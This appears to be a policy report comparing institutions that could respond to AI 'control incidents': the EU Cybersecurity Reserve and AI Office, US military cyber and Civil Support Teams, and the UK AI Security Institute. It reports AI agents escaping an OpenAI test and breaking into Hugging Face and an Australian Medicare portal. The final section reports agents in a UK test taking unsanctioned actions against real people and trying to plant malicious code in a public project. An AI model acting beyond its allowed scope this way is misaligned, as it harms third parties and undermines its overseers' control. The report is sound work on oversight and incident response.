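Under the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), only a country's cyber response team or crisis authority can ask the reserve to help a hospital or power company under attack, and it must do so through a single national contact point. The request must describe the likely impact, the help needed and the steps already taken. CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, makes requests on their behalf. Countries outside the EU need both an agreement and the member states' authorisation.

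National authorities can use the reserve only for organisations in critical sectors, such as health and energy, and only for serious cybersecurity incidents. They could use it if an AI agent broke into a hospital's servers, but probably not if an agent made unauthorised payments without breaching anyone's security, although that could also be a control incident.

ENISA must answer a request from a member state or CERT-EU within 48 hours, and the firm begins work only after that. The Act requires firms to be able to help "within a short timeframe" but doesn't specify how short, so the reserve has no guaranteed activation time. If ENISA had taken the full 48 hours to answer a request made at the start of the three-day intrusion at Hugging Face, the attack would have been two-thirds over before a contractor could begin.

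When several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission consider how severe each incident is, what kind of organisation it affects and whether it could spread to other countries. If requests are equally urgent, those from member states take priority over those from EU institutions and non-EU countries.

ENISA can also reserve a firm's services in advance. If no incident uses them up, they can go towards exercises, training or other preparation, on terms the firm sets out in its bid. This is a good solution to the idle staffing that hurt the Civilian Response Corps, because the customer gets something useful even in a quiet year. Exercises also let the firm learn its customer's systems.

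### How ENISA chooses the firms

Firms must show that they have done similar work for national authorities or critical organisations. Their staff need security clearance where a member state requires it, and firms must be able to work in the languages their customers need. Once the EU has a certification scheme for such firms, they will have two years to obtain a certificate.

Every firm must also pass an assessment of who controls it, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. The firm's ultimate owners must be EU countries or their citizens, or come from a few other eligible countries. The reserve had 47 trusted providers by June 2026, according to Poireault's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

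The reserve is smaller than that number suggests. The contract for the EU's institutions drew 14 bids, and ENISA chose three firms, from Croatia, Romania and Belgium (ENISA, 2026). Together they can receive at most €1.2 million over three years. The Polish contract went to two bidders and is capped at €900,000 over three years (ENISA, 2026). That money also has to pay for preparation under an older programme. The cap works out to €300,000 a year, roughly the cost of one full-time specialist.

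### The AI Office and its staff

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 and announced that May that it would have more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. By the summer of 2026 it had about 145, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS. Unlike the Civilian Response Corps, which never reached its planned size, the office did so in little more than two years.

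Only about a quarter of those people supervise the most powerful models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put their unit at 36 people in late July, and Dagens PS estimated about 35. In late September the New York Times reported that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined this unit, it should have roughly doubled by September. Either they joined other parts of the office, or AP was describing much the same group as Stan.

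Dagens PS reported that the work would probably require more than 150 people. Eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech website AI Founders. The think tanks want stricter enforcement, so their target is partly a political demand. Still, 40 people is a small team for supervising companies that release new models every few months.

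Hiring has been slow, and Dagens PS blames this largely on EU pay scales, which make it hard to match salaries at AI companies. Commission jobs are also generally open only to EU citizens. This excludes most American specialists and, since Brexit, most British ones, even though the biggest AI companies are American and one of the largest groups of government AI testers is in London.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. These experts could bring skills the office cannot hire, but panel members do not appear to have any duty to drop their other work in an emergency.

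### What the office can demand from developers

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission can now investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

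The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

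One set of requests sought information from developers about their models' safety and security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

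A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false or misleading answers. If the replies are not good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. According to AP, the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations. These powers address a serious gap in the Hugging Face case, where outside investigators depended on OpenAI's consent.

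But the powers are meant for checking whether a developer is obeying the law, and using them takes time. An official has to decide what to ask for, give the company time to reply and then understand the answer. During an incident, the Commission could order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the EU market. The developer would still have to carry out the order, and the office would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether it had.

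An order to withdraw a model would also draw a political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Such dialogue may work well for routine supervision, but a company and a regulator can easily disagree about how urgent an incident is.

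It is also unclear whether the July attack would have fallen under the Act. The law generally exempts tests done before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. But one of the two models behind them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, so the exemption might not have covered everything. Because of this uncertainty, lawyers could spend the first days of an incident arguing about whether the office has any right to ask questions.

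### Reporting serious incidents

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible ways to correct them. These include incidents that cause deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets more precise deadlines. It gives them two days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but Meta has not.

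If OpenAI's agent had broken into a European health agency instead of the Australian Medicare portal, and the breach had been serious enough, the five-day deadline would have applied. Counting from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team recorded the actual break-in, that deadline would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before the company wrote to Services Australia.

The breach might not have counted, because nobody found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The first report would have gone to the AI Office, which would then have had to warn the health agency. If the email went unread in Brussels, that warning could be delayed just as it could in Canberra. The office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could bring in reports that a company would rather not make.

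### Two bodies that do not fit together

If an AI agent broke into a Polish hospital today, the national authorities could ask the reserve for help. A contractor could examine the hospital's servers, preserve evidence and help restore its systems. Meanwhile, the AI Office could question the developer. The contractor would have no right to see the developer's records, and the AI Office would have few people available to help at the hospital.

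The AI Office could not fill this gap by calling on the reserve, because it is not one of the authorities that can request help. CERT-EU can request it, but only on behalf of EU institutions affected by an incident. Staff from the office could advise the hospital informally or join the contractor on site, but they would come from the same group of about 40 people that has to supervise every major developer.

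This is partly because the Commission designed the reserve in 2023 for ordinary cyberattacks, when AI agents could do far less. The two bodies could prepare for an AI incident by running exercises together, and ENISA could require AI skills in future contracts. That requirement probably would not need a new law, because the Act lets ENISA develop extra criteria with the member states.

### How strong is the case for contracts?

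The main argument for contracts is speed. The reserve took nine months to make its first deployment, while the US Department of Homeland Security took seven years to open its cyber hiring system. But ENISA already had a similar programme and experienced buyers, and its first deployment probably relied on an emergency exemption. A government without these advantages would probably take closer to the 15 months ENISA needed to sign the Polish contract, or longer.

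Contractors are also likely to have up-to-date skills, because they handle attacks on other customers between government jobs. This advantage is clear for ordinary cyber work but much less certain for AI incidents. The Act's selection criteria do not mention AI, and a firm that is good at restoring hospital servers may not know why an AI agent broke into them.

The biggest problem with contracts is still the conflict of interest when a responder also works for the developer, because it could lose business by showing that a major customer had been careless. A responder that already works for the victim can be helpful because it knows the victim's systems, unless its own mistakes helped the attacker get in.

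The Act contains some protection. A bidder must show that its governing structure is transparent and unlikely to compromise its impartiality or cause conflicts of interest. Its staff must have the "highest degree of professional integrity, independence, responsibility", and the firm must keep evidence and findings confidential.

These checks mostly take place when the firm bids, before anyone knows which company an incident will involve. The Act's criteria for assessing a request do not include another check for conflicts. The impartiality rule names only the provider, whereas the confidentiality rule also covers subcontractors. This matters because certSIGN, a Romanian firm serving the EU's institutions, planned to pass 80% of the contract's value to subcontractors.

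The ownership test happens to give some protection against conflicts of interest. It would probably exclude an American firm such as CrowdStrike, which worked for OpenAI in July. European firms are perhaps less likely to depend on American AI developers for business, but also less likely to know how those developers' systems work.

It would be safer to use contractors mainly to restore victims' systems and collect evidence from them, and to leave questions about the developer's conduct to public employees. ENISA also ranks the winning firms in each contract, so it could probably turn to the second if the first had a conflict of interest. But ENISA might not know about the conflict, because security firms often keep their client lists confidential.

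## Military units built for cyber and weapons emergencies

Armed forces keep some units ready to deploy within hours. A government that wants fast help in an AI incident could build similar units or use the existing ones. But many took years to build. The US Defense Department spent about six years setting up its cyber teams. The National Guard, whose mostly part-time soldiers normally serve under state governors, needed more than three years to prepare its first teams for attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

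### The Cyber Mission Force, 2012 to 2018

The Cyber Mission Force carries out operations for US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for fighting on computer networks. The Defense Department planned 133 teams in 2012 and began funding them in fiscal year 2014, according to GAO's *DOD Training* (2019). Some teams attack enemy networks in support of military commanders, while others defend the country against serious cyberattacks or protect the military's own networks. The full force was planned at nearly 6,200 people, so an average team would have about 47. Teams include intelligence analysts, linguists and cyber specialists, and civilians and contractors serve alongside the soldiers.

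The military declares new units ready in two steps. The first, initial operating capability, means that a unit has passed a minimum threshold and can carry out its basic mission. All 133 teams had reached this step by 21 October 2016, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Cyber Command Mission Force Teams Achieve Initial Operating Capability*, and DefenceTalk put their combined strength at about 5,000. Cyber Command warned that the label did not describe the teams' overall readiness for combat.

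Full operational capability means a team can perform its mission as designed. The dates below come from *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational* (Bertuca, 2018), and the team numbers come from *USAF Cyber Mission Force teams reach ‘full operational capability’* (Air Combat Command) and *Air Force Cyber Mission Force teams reach full operational capability* (Biermann, 2018).

| Service | Teams | Fully operational |
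|---|---|---|
| Army | 41 | September 2017 |
| Navy | 40 | October 2017 |
| Marine Corps | 13 | January 2018 |
| Air Force | 39 | May 2018 |

The force therefore took about four years to reach a minimum standard and six to reach its planned one. Some teams were probably used before they were fully operational, since Cyber Command let them count live operations towards their training.

That training has four phases. Recruits first learn a military specialty, such as signals intelligence. They then take courses for their role on a cyber team, such as the 14 that every intelligence analyst takes. After that, they train as a team, and they keep practising once that training ends. Cyber Command saved time by borrowing courses, teachers and buildings. Many of the courses came from the school run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which now also has an AI security centre. Officials told GAO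 that relying on the NSA had let them set up the teams quickly.

They also let experienced people skip courses. Between 2013 and 2018, members made about 700 exemption requests, and about 85% of applicants were excused from at least one course. An AI team would need a similar procedure, since an engineer from a frontier lab would not need an introductory class on language models.

### Fully operational but short of trained people

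U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018) announced on 17 May that the force had reached that milestone early. By November, many of its teams no longer had all the trained people they needed, and officials described readiness as "generally low".

The services had moved people between teams, which may have helped some teams qualify but left gaps in others. A team could lose the members who had been evaluated after it passed. Security clearances took a long time, and busy teams had little time to train. Cyber Command's leaders had also told their staff to prioritize reaching full operational capability by October 2018 over day-to-day readiness.

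Cyber Command responded by giving every member a unique identifier, so it could see when someone changed teams. It also began requiring an evaluated exercise or operation every 12 months for the best training rating. GAO noted some improvement in later readiness reports and made no recommendation on that point.

The reserve teams were expected to take longer to become fully operational. In February 2017 the head of Cyber Command endorsed 21 more teams from the Army Reserve and the Army National Guard, with just over 800 people in total. They were due to reach full operational capability by 30 September 2024, more than seven years later, although they had about an eighth as many members as the first 133 teams.

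Part of the reason is that reservists generally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 38 days. Most had to arrange time off from their jobs to take the cyber courses, so even a few extra days were difficult. The Army sent travelling instructors to save them the journey. Part-time AI experts would have the same difficulty if they needed long courses, so a reserve would do better to recruit people who already have most of the skills.

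### The National Guard's Civil Support Teams

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Civil Support Teams identify dangerous substances and advise the police, fire crews and other officials handling an emergency. The idea for the teams followed the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. A January 1998 military study proposed ten teams of 22 people, according to StrategyPage (2004).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
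| May 1998 | President Bill Clinton announces the ten teams |
| January 2000 | Planned date for the teams to become operational |
| January 2001 | Auditors report that no team has its certificate |
| July and August 2001 | The Secretary of Defense certifies the first nine teams |
| 11 September 2001 | New York's team goes to the World Trade Center |
| May 2006 | 36 of a planned 55 teams have certificates |
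| July 2008 | 53 of the 55 have certificates |

Reaching 53 teams took a decade, but Congress added them in stages, so each one took less time than that to build. The 40 months between Clinton's speech and the attack on New York are a better guide. New York's team began preparing within seconds of the first crash and set out shortly after the towers collapsed, according to *Right & Left of Boom*, an article from NGAUS, the National Guard's lobbying association. The team quickly established that the attackers had not released chemical or biological agents. AI specialists could similarly help with triage by telling responders early when an incident is an ordinary cyberattack.

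Eight months earlier, the programme had been in serious trouble. The Defense Department had spent about $143 million on it, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management of National Guard Weapons of Mass Destruction-Civil Support Teams* (2001). All ten teams had passed an outside evaluation, but none had received its laboratory van, the main tool for identifying an unknown substance. Only five were fully staffed, and all ten were short of protective equipment. About 65 recruits had taken a three-week course on nuclear, biological and chemical defence instead of the usual 16 weeks.

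The auditors mostly blamed the special Army office in charge. It had written its own operating rules and bought its own equipment without making proper use of the Army's existing experts. It had also set an impossible schedule by moving the deadline for certifying the ten teams from fiscal year 2002, as the original study had allowed, to 2000. Nine teams qualified by August 2001 and the tenth in October, the first month of fiscal year 2002, so the earlier deadline saved almost no time.

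The Army defended its evaluations and objected to delaying the certificates. Under the Army's criteria, a team could pass if it could do many parts of its mission, but the law required proficiency in all of them. By 2006 each team had to be ready for its full mission, and GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2006) found the certified teams ready to do their job. That audit is much better evidence than the early evaluations, because GAO questioned all 55 teams, visited 14 and watched one find substances hidden in a warehouse.

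### What a team costs and how fast it leaves

A National Guard Civil Support Team has 22 members, who serve full time, unlike most of the Guard. Eight of them enter contaminated areas and take samples. The others handle command, operations, medical and laboratory work, communications and supplies. One of the team's vehicles carries radio, data and video links, and another is a mobile laboratory for identifying chemical, biological and radioactive material.

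Setting up a team cost about $7.7 million in 2006, and running it cost $3.4 million a year, or about $155,000 per member. Running all 55 teams cost $189 million a year, plus about $65 million in 2006 for shared expenses such as aircraft and special courses. These figures exclude buildings.

A new team needed 18 to 24 months to become certified. Depending on the job, a member received 376 to 1,148 hours of individual training in the first two years, or up to about 29 working weeks. Each team also held 12 group exercises a year, and Army evaluators assessed it every 18 months.

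The National Guard says an advance party must be able to leave within 90 minutes and the rest of the team within three hours. Teams take turns being on call at this speed for other states. In 2006 the Guard divided the country into six regions, each with one team on three hours' notice and a second ready to take its place. The other teams trained or took leave, but still had to be able to respond within 72 hours.

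Even so, a team of 22 has few people who can fill in for an absent specialist. The inspector general's auditors noted that most of the critical specialist posts had only one person each. A small AI team would have the same weakness if, for example, only one member knew how to examine a model's training records.

From 2001 to 2005, the teams carried out 5,094 missions other than training. Only 405 of these were responses to a request for help at an incident. In most of the rest, the teams gave advice or technical help, sometimes by telephone. By the time of NGAUS' article, there were 57 teams, which took part in more than 3,000 events in a year, including exercises, or about one a week for each team.

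This work made the teams useful but also caused arguments about their purpose. A Guard official told the states in 2004 that the teams should respond only to attacks or threatened attacks. In GAO's survey, 92% of commanders thought the teams should also respond to accidents and natural disasters. After Hurricane Katrina, 18 teams sent people or vehicles, often to restore communications.

A government would also have to decide which incidents an AI team should handle. If the team could respond only to confirmed control incidents, it might sit idle while officials worked out whether an event qualified. But it might have nobody free for a serious incident if it answered every call about a faulty chatbot.

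### The Immediate Response Force

The Army's usual benchmark for speed is the Immediate Response Force, built around the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Its paratroopers must be able to leave for anywhere in the world within 18 hours. Task & Purpose's *‘We’re always ready’* puts the number who must meet that deadline at a company of about 200 or more, while Cox (2020), in *Emergency Paratrooper Deployment Is First for New Army Response Force*, puts it at a full battalion.

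On the morning of 31 December 2019, after a crowd of militia members and supporters stormed the US embassy in Baghdad, some paratroopers were called in from leave. They were loading aircraft early the next morning and landing in Kuwait by 2 January. But about 100 Marines had flown to the embassy on 31 December because they were already stationed nearby in Kuwait, and the crowd began to leave on 1 January. In an AI incident, the equivalent of those Marines might be an official who already has an account on the developer's systems.

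The paratroopers have practical advantages that few civilian teams share. They must deploy when ordered and can face a military court if they refuse, whereas a civilian employee who refuses may lose a job. They also draw the same salary while they wait, so nobody has to find money to pay them when they deploy.

The division's three brigades take six-month turns as the first to deploy, and the next one moves up as soon as the first leaves. Soldiers on the highest alert must answer a recall within two hours and can take leave only if they can get back in time. The Army can demand this for six months because it has other soldiers to take over.

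Air Force cargo planes are also ready to collect the paratroopers from an airfield beside their base. In June 2020 a company left in eight hours, partly because it was only going to Washington, D.C.

Finally, the division practises the whole sequence. In one surprise exercise, more than 600 paratroopers jumped over Texas less than 24 hours after the call (Army Times, *82nd Airborne soldiers sharpen skills for global response force mission*, 2016). An August 2023 exercise involved the division's headquarters and all three brigades (U.S. Army, *82nd Airborne Division training exercise enhances readiness as nations Immediate Response Force*, 2023). Repeated practice can reveal small problems, such as an out-of-date telephone number, before they delay a real departure.

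All this is expensive, and the government may seldom use it. Cox reports that before the Baghdad call, the division had gone nine years without a short-notice deployment of this kind. It then had three in two years. The Army was also able to set up the force quickly in 2018 only because it renamed and reorganised an older one. The division dates from 1917, so its 18-hour standard is almost no guide to how long a new team would take to build.

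### Technology executives in uniform

The Army has also tried giving outside experts a military rank. On 13 June 2025 it swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had worked for both Palantir and OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, consists of part-time senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

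The duties of the tech executives in the US Army's Executive Innovation Corps were vague at first, as the headline of Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025) suggests. A year later, the Army said they had advised on munitions supply data, investment in its factories and depots, autonomous systems and defence against drones (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026.

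The executives entered by direct commission, which makes a civilian an officer without the usual military career. The Army told Sampson that it had cut the process from more than 18 months to around six. That is still far too long for anyone recruited during an emergency, though it is reasonable for people recruited beforehand.

Many soldiers disliked the arrangement. According to El País's *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU dirigida por ejecutivos* (2026), the executives became lieutenant colonels after about four weeks of training, while career officers usually need 15 to 20 years to reach that rank. Two of the executives forgot to salute the Army's top general at the ceremony. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a retired Spanish colonel, pointed out that a lower rank would have made it awkward for them to speak directly to commanders. An AI reserve could avoid this dispute over rank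 by giving its members a civilian title and a clear right to brief whoever is in charge.

The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all had Pentagon contracts, and the four executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the department, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The Army replied that the executives would take no part in government contract decisions. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would try to prevent conflicts of interest between the executives and their companies.

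That reply covers only the most obvious conflict. An adviser could steer the Army towards a kind of technology his company sells without seeing a contract. The article on recusal also reported that almost nobody was systematically checking for conflicts.

### What soldiers may do inside the country

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act. Congress has added narrower exceptions for emergencies involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none for AI incidents. Federal troops can still give technical help to a civilian agency that asks for it, but the agency's own officers would have to make any searches and arrests.

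The 1878 act does not apply to National Guard members under a governor's command, even when the federal government pays them. Civil Support Teams normally work this way, though the president can place them under federal command. But this arrangement lets governors refuse to send them. Some states never acknowledged requests for their teams during the 2005 hurricanes, and at least one refused. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up over the southern states in 2003, some state authorities and commanders declined to help collect debris because they did not consider it a proper mission.

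Military responders also have to leave most evidence collection to the police. In September 2000 the FBI told its field offices that soldiers, including Guard members, would not collect evidence unless law enforcement authorised it or the FBI requested it. The Civil Support Teams had been advertising their ability to take samples before their managers had settled the matter with the FBI. For AI incidents, a government should decide in advance who may copy a developer's logs, or a court could throw out the evidence.

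A military cyber team has no general right to enter a private company's network or read its records. The company can invite the team in, or a law enforcement agency can get a court order and ask the team for technical advice. In July, a military team could have set out within three hours to help Hugging Face if the company had asked, but it could still have had no access to OpenAI's records.

Some companies would probably hesitate to invite a military unit in. Cyber Command also attacks foreign networks, so a developer with customers abroad might not want the command's staff near its models. A civilian team would be easier for companies to accept.

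The military had about 61,000 service members and civilians in cyber organisations, plus more than 9,500 contractors, according to GAO (2025). That is about 25 times as many people as CISA employed at the end of 2025. In a very large incident, the government would probably have to borrow people from the military, perhaps to rebuild networks or search thousands of machines for copies of an AI agent.

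### What a civilian body could copy

A team's time on standby is the simplest thing to pay for. At the Civil Support Teams' 2006 cost per member, a 40-person team would cost about $6 million a year. AI specialists earn much more than most soldiers, so the $12 million assumed earlier for a standing team is more realistic. It would be difficult to persuade Congress to keep paying for the team in a year without incidents.

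Rotation also costs money, because it requires more people than any one incident does. If a 40-person team used the paratroopers' three-group system, only about 13 people would be on the highest alert at a time. Each group would need its own specialists in areas such as model behaviour and forensics, or the team's abilities would depend on which group was on alert when an incident happened.

Exercises and outside evaluations cost less, and a law could require them. The evaluators should come from another agency and should fail any team that arrives without its main equipment. They should also re-evaluate a team after a large turnover of staff. Cyber Command requires a team to requalify when half its members have changed.

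Congress could only partly establish a legal duty to deploy. It could make deployment a condition of a government job and remove supervisors' right to refuse, which would fix one weakness of the State Department's standby roster. It could also create an unarmed uniformed service like the Public Health Service's officer corps, whose members go where they are sent. Reservists from private companies would be harder to compel, because an engineer with a well-paid job has little to fear from losing a part-time government post. For them, the government would depend mostly on goodwill, pay and job protection.

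Aircraft matter less for AI incidents because much of the work can happen remotely. The nearest equivalent is access to the developer's systems, which a government cannot get with money alone. It needs an agreement with the company or a new law.

The training system is probably the hardest advantage to copy. The Cyber Mission Force could use schools that the Navy and the NSA already ran, and the Civil Support Teams could eventually draw on the Army's chemical weapons experts. No comparable public program teaches people to investigate a frontier model that has escaped its limits, so a civilian body would have to write its own courses.

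The Guard's teams also have political support, which no statute can guarantee. Every state has a team, so members of Congress have a local reason to defend them. In 2013 the Pentagon wanted to cut the number of teams to save money. The Boston Marathon was bombed on the day lawmakers were due to discuss the proposal. The Massachusetts team responded to the attack, and Congress rejected the cut.

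## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models for the British government. It began in 2023 as a taskforce and, without needing a new law, was testing unreleased models about ten months after the first announcement. The institute employs people who could diagnose an AI incident, but its published role is research and testing, and developers can refuse to work with it.

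### From taskforce to institute

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly (2023). *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a LessWrong post, reports that the government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, with similar "agility and delegated authority". The new taskforce's purpose was still loosely defined. Ministers had offered the money to help the country adopt safe AI, and they did not rename the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, to stress its work on severe risks, until September, as they told the UK Parliament.

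Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join. The table shows the team's growth, based on Hogarth's progress reports.

| Date | Step | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Hogarth arrives | One researcher with three years' experience |
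| 7 September 2023 | First progress report, after 11 weeks | More than 50 years' combined experience |
| 30 October 2023 | Second progress report | 150 years |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | |
| 5 February 2024 | Tests of unreleased models have begun | 23 technical researchers with 168 years |
| May 2024 | Fourth progress report | More than 30 technical researchers |

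Combined years of experience can make a team look stronger than it is, because one part-time professor can add a decade to the total. The number of researchers is a more useful measure. The institute recruited 23 in under eight months, which was quick compared with the US Department of Homeland Security's cyber hiring or the growth of the EU's AI safety unit.

The institute became permanent at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Hogarth (2024) reports in *AI Safety Institute* that nine AI companies agreed there to let governments test their next models before and after release. He also set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The institute took its present name in February 2025.

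Testing is a form of oversight, so these dates do not show how long it would take to build an incident response team. For that, the same researchers would also need an on-call rota, agreements with the police and cyber agencies, and practice working in other organisations' emergencies.

### Why the taskforce could hire quickly

The taskforce mostly followed ordinary rules, although Hogarth called it a "start-up inside government". According to its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), DSIT's top civil servant was accountable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and appointments had to comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Starting inside an existing department saved the time needed to pass a law and set up a new agency.

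Political backing probably mattered more than any exemption. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Secretary of State. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. He knew how to get Whitehall to make decisions, and officials elsewhere would have known that Downing Street had sent him. The HealthCare.gov rescue and the Afghanistan surge also had political backing.

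The taskforce also borrowed people who would not have taken a permanent government job. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. Outside organisations such as the security firm Trail of Bits helped develop the tests. The taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October 2023, according to Hogarth (2023), and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024.

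But borrowed staff leave sooner. Krueger returned to academia after six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October, but by February she had agreed to find other ways of working with it.

Well-known researchers attracted others. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth's team that the taskforce might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director about seven months later. By then the taskforce had recruited an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI.

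New recruits could start useful work soon after they arrived because Downing Street's data science team helped to provide computing power and the leading companies had promised access to their models. Specialists who join a government may well return to industry if they have to wait six months for a computer.

Between early September and the end of October 2023, as the summit approached, the team's combined experience rose from just over 50 years to 150. In the next three months it rose by only 18. Hogarth wrote that he had used the period after the summit to consolidate the team, so some of the slowdown was deliberate, but the deadline of a summit with the Prime Minister on stage must have sped up the earlier growth.

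It is hard to tell how much higher pay helped the institute recruit, because the first, third and fourth progress reports give no salaries. Hogarth emphasized public service and the chance to change how governments handle AI risks. Unlike the European Commission, the institute could also recruit from around the world. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies that employ most of the experts.

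### Budget

| Date | Money |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| June 2025 | £240 million in the government's Spending Review |
| 2026 | About £66 million a year |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million |

The 2025 figure comes from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the annual budget from Mint's *AI oversight*, and the latest grant from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That grant equals almost two years of the current budget. The equivalent American body gets $10 million a year, according to Mint.

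At recent exchange rates, the institute's £66 million is about seven times the $12 million assumed earlier for a standing team of 40 specialists. That money covers much more than salaries, including research grants, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of specialists. Still, the British government could fund 40 responders for much less than it already spends on testing.

In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham also decided to make the institute part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In an August job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), AISI promises "direct lines to No. 10". In an emergency, this could reduce the kind of delay that Australian officials had in passing news of the Medicare breach upwards.

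### The test incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the institute had to handle an incident that began with its own tests. Staff had set AI agents a cyber security challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, they had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but its maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

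On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The testing team began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had declared a security incident, ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated tools and expert readers to see whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

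The institute responded quickly, and much faster than OpenAI did when it shut down its own agents that month. But the institute had far fewer systems to search. It also owned the machines, so it could stop everything without asking anyone. If the agents had belonged to a developer, the institute's staff would have had to persuade the company to stop them.

Detection was less impressive. The unsanctioned behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came the following Tuesday from general security monitoring, because nothing was set up to watch the tests as they ran. The traffic that triggered the alert may have started only on Tuesday, so the dates do not prove that the institute missed anything over the weekend. A response team would still need someone on duty at weekends, and it is unclear whether the institute has round-the-clock cover.

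The institute published its account in the first week of August, about a week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other people affected. OpenAI took far longer to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. The institute still decided for itself what to disclose. It planned an independent review by METR, one of the two organisations that had examined the Hugging Face attack, but had not settled the review's scope when it published its account.

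The institute was partly to blame. A setup mistake in some runs led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless they went beyond it. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone because they had not thought it necessary. It is therefore debatable whether this was a control incident. The agents went beyond the scope of the test, but the institute had set few explicit limits and had given them internet access.

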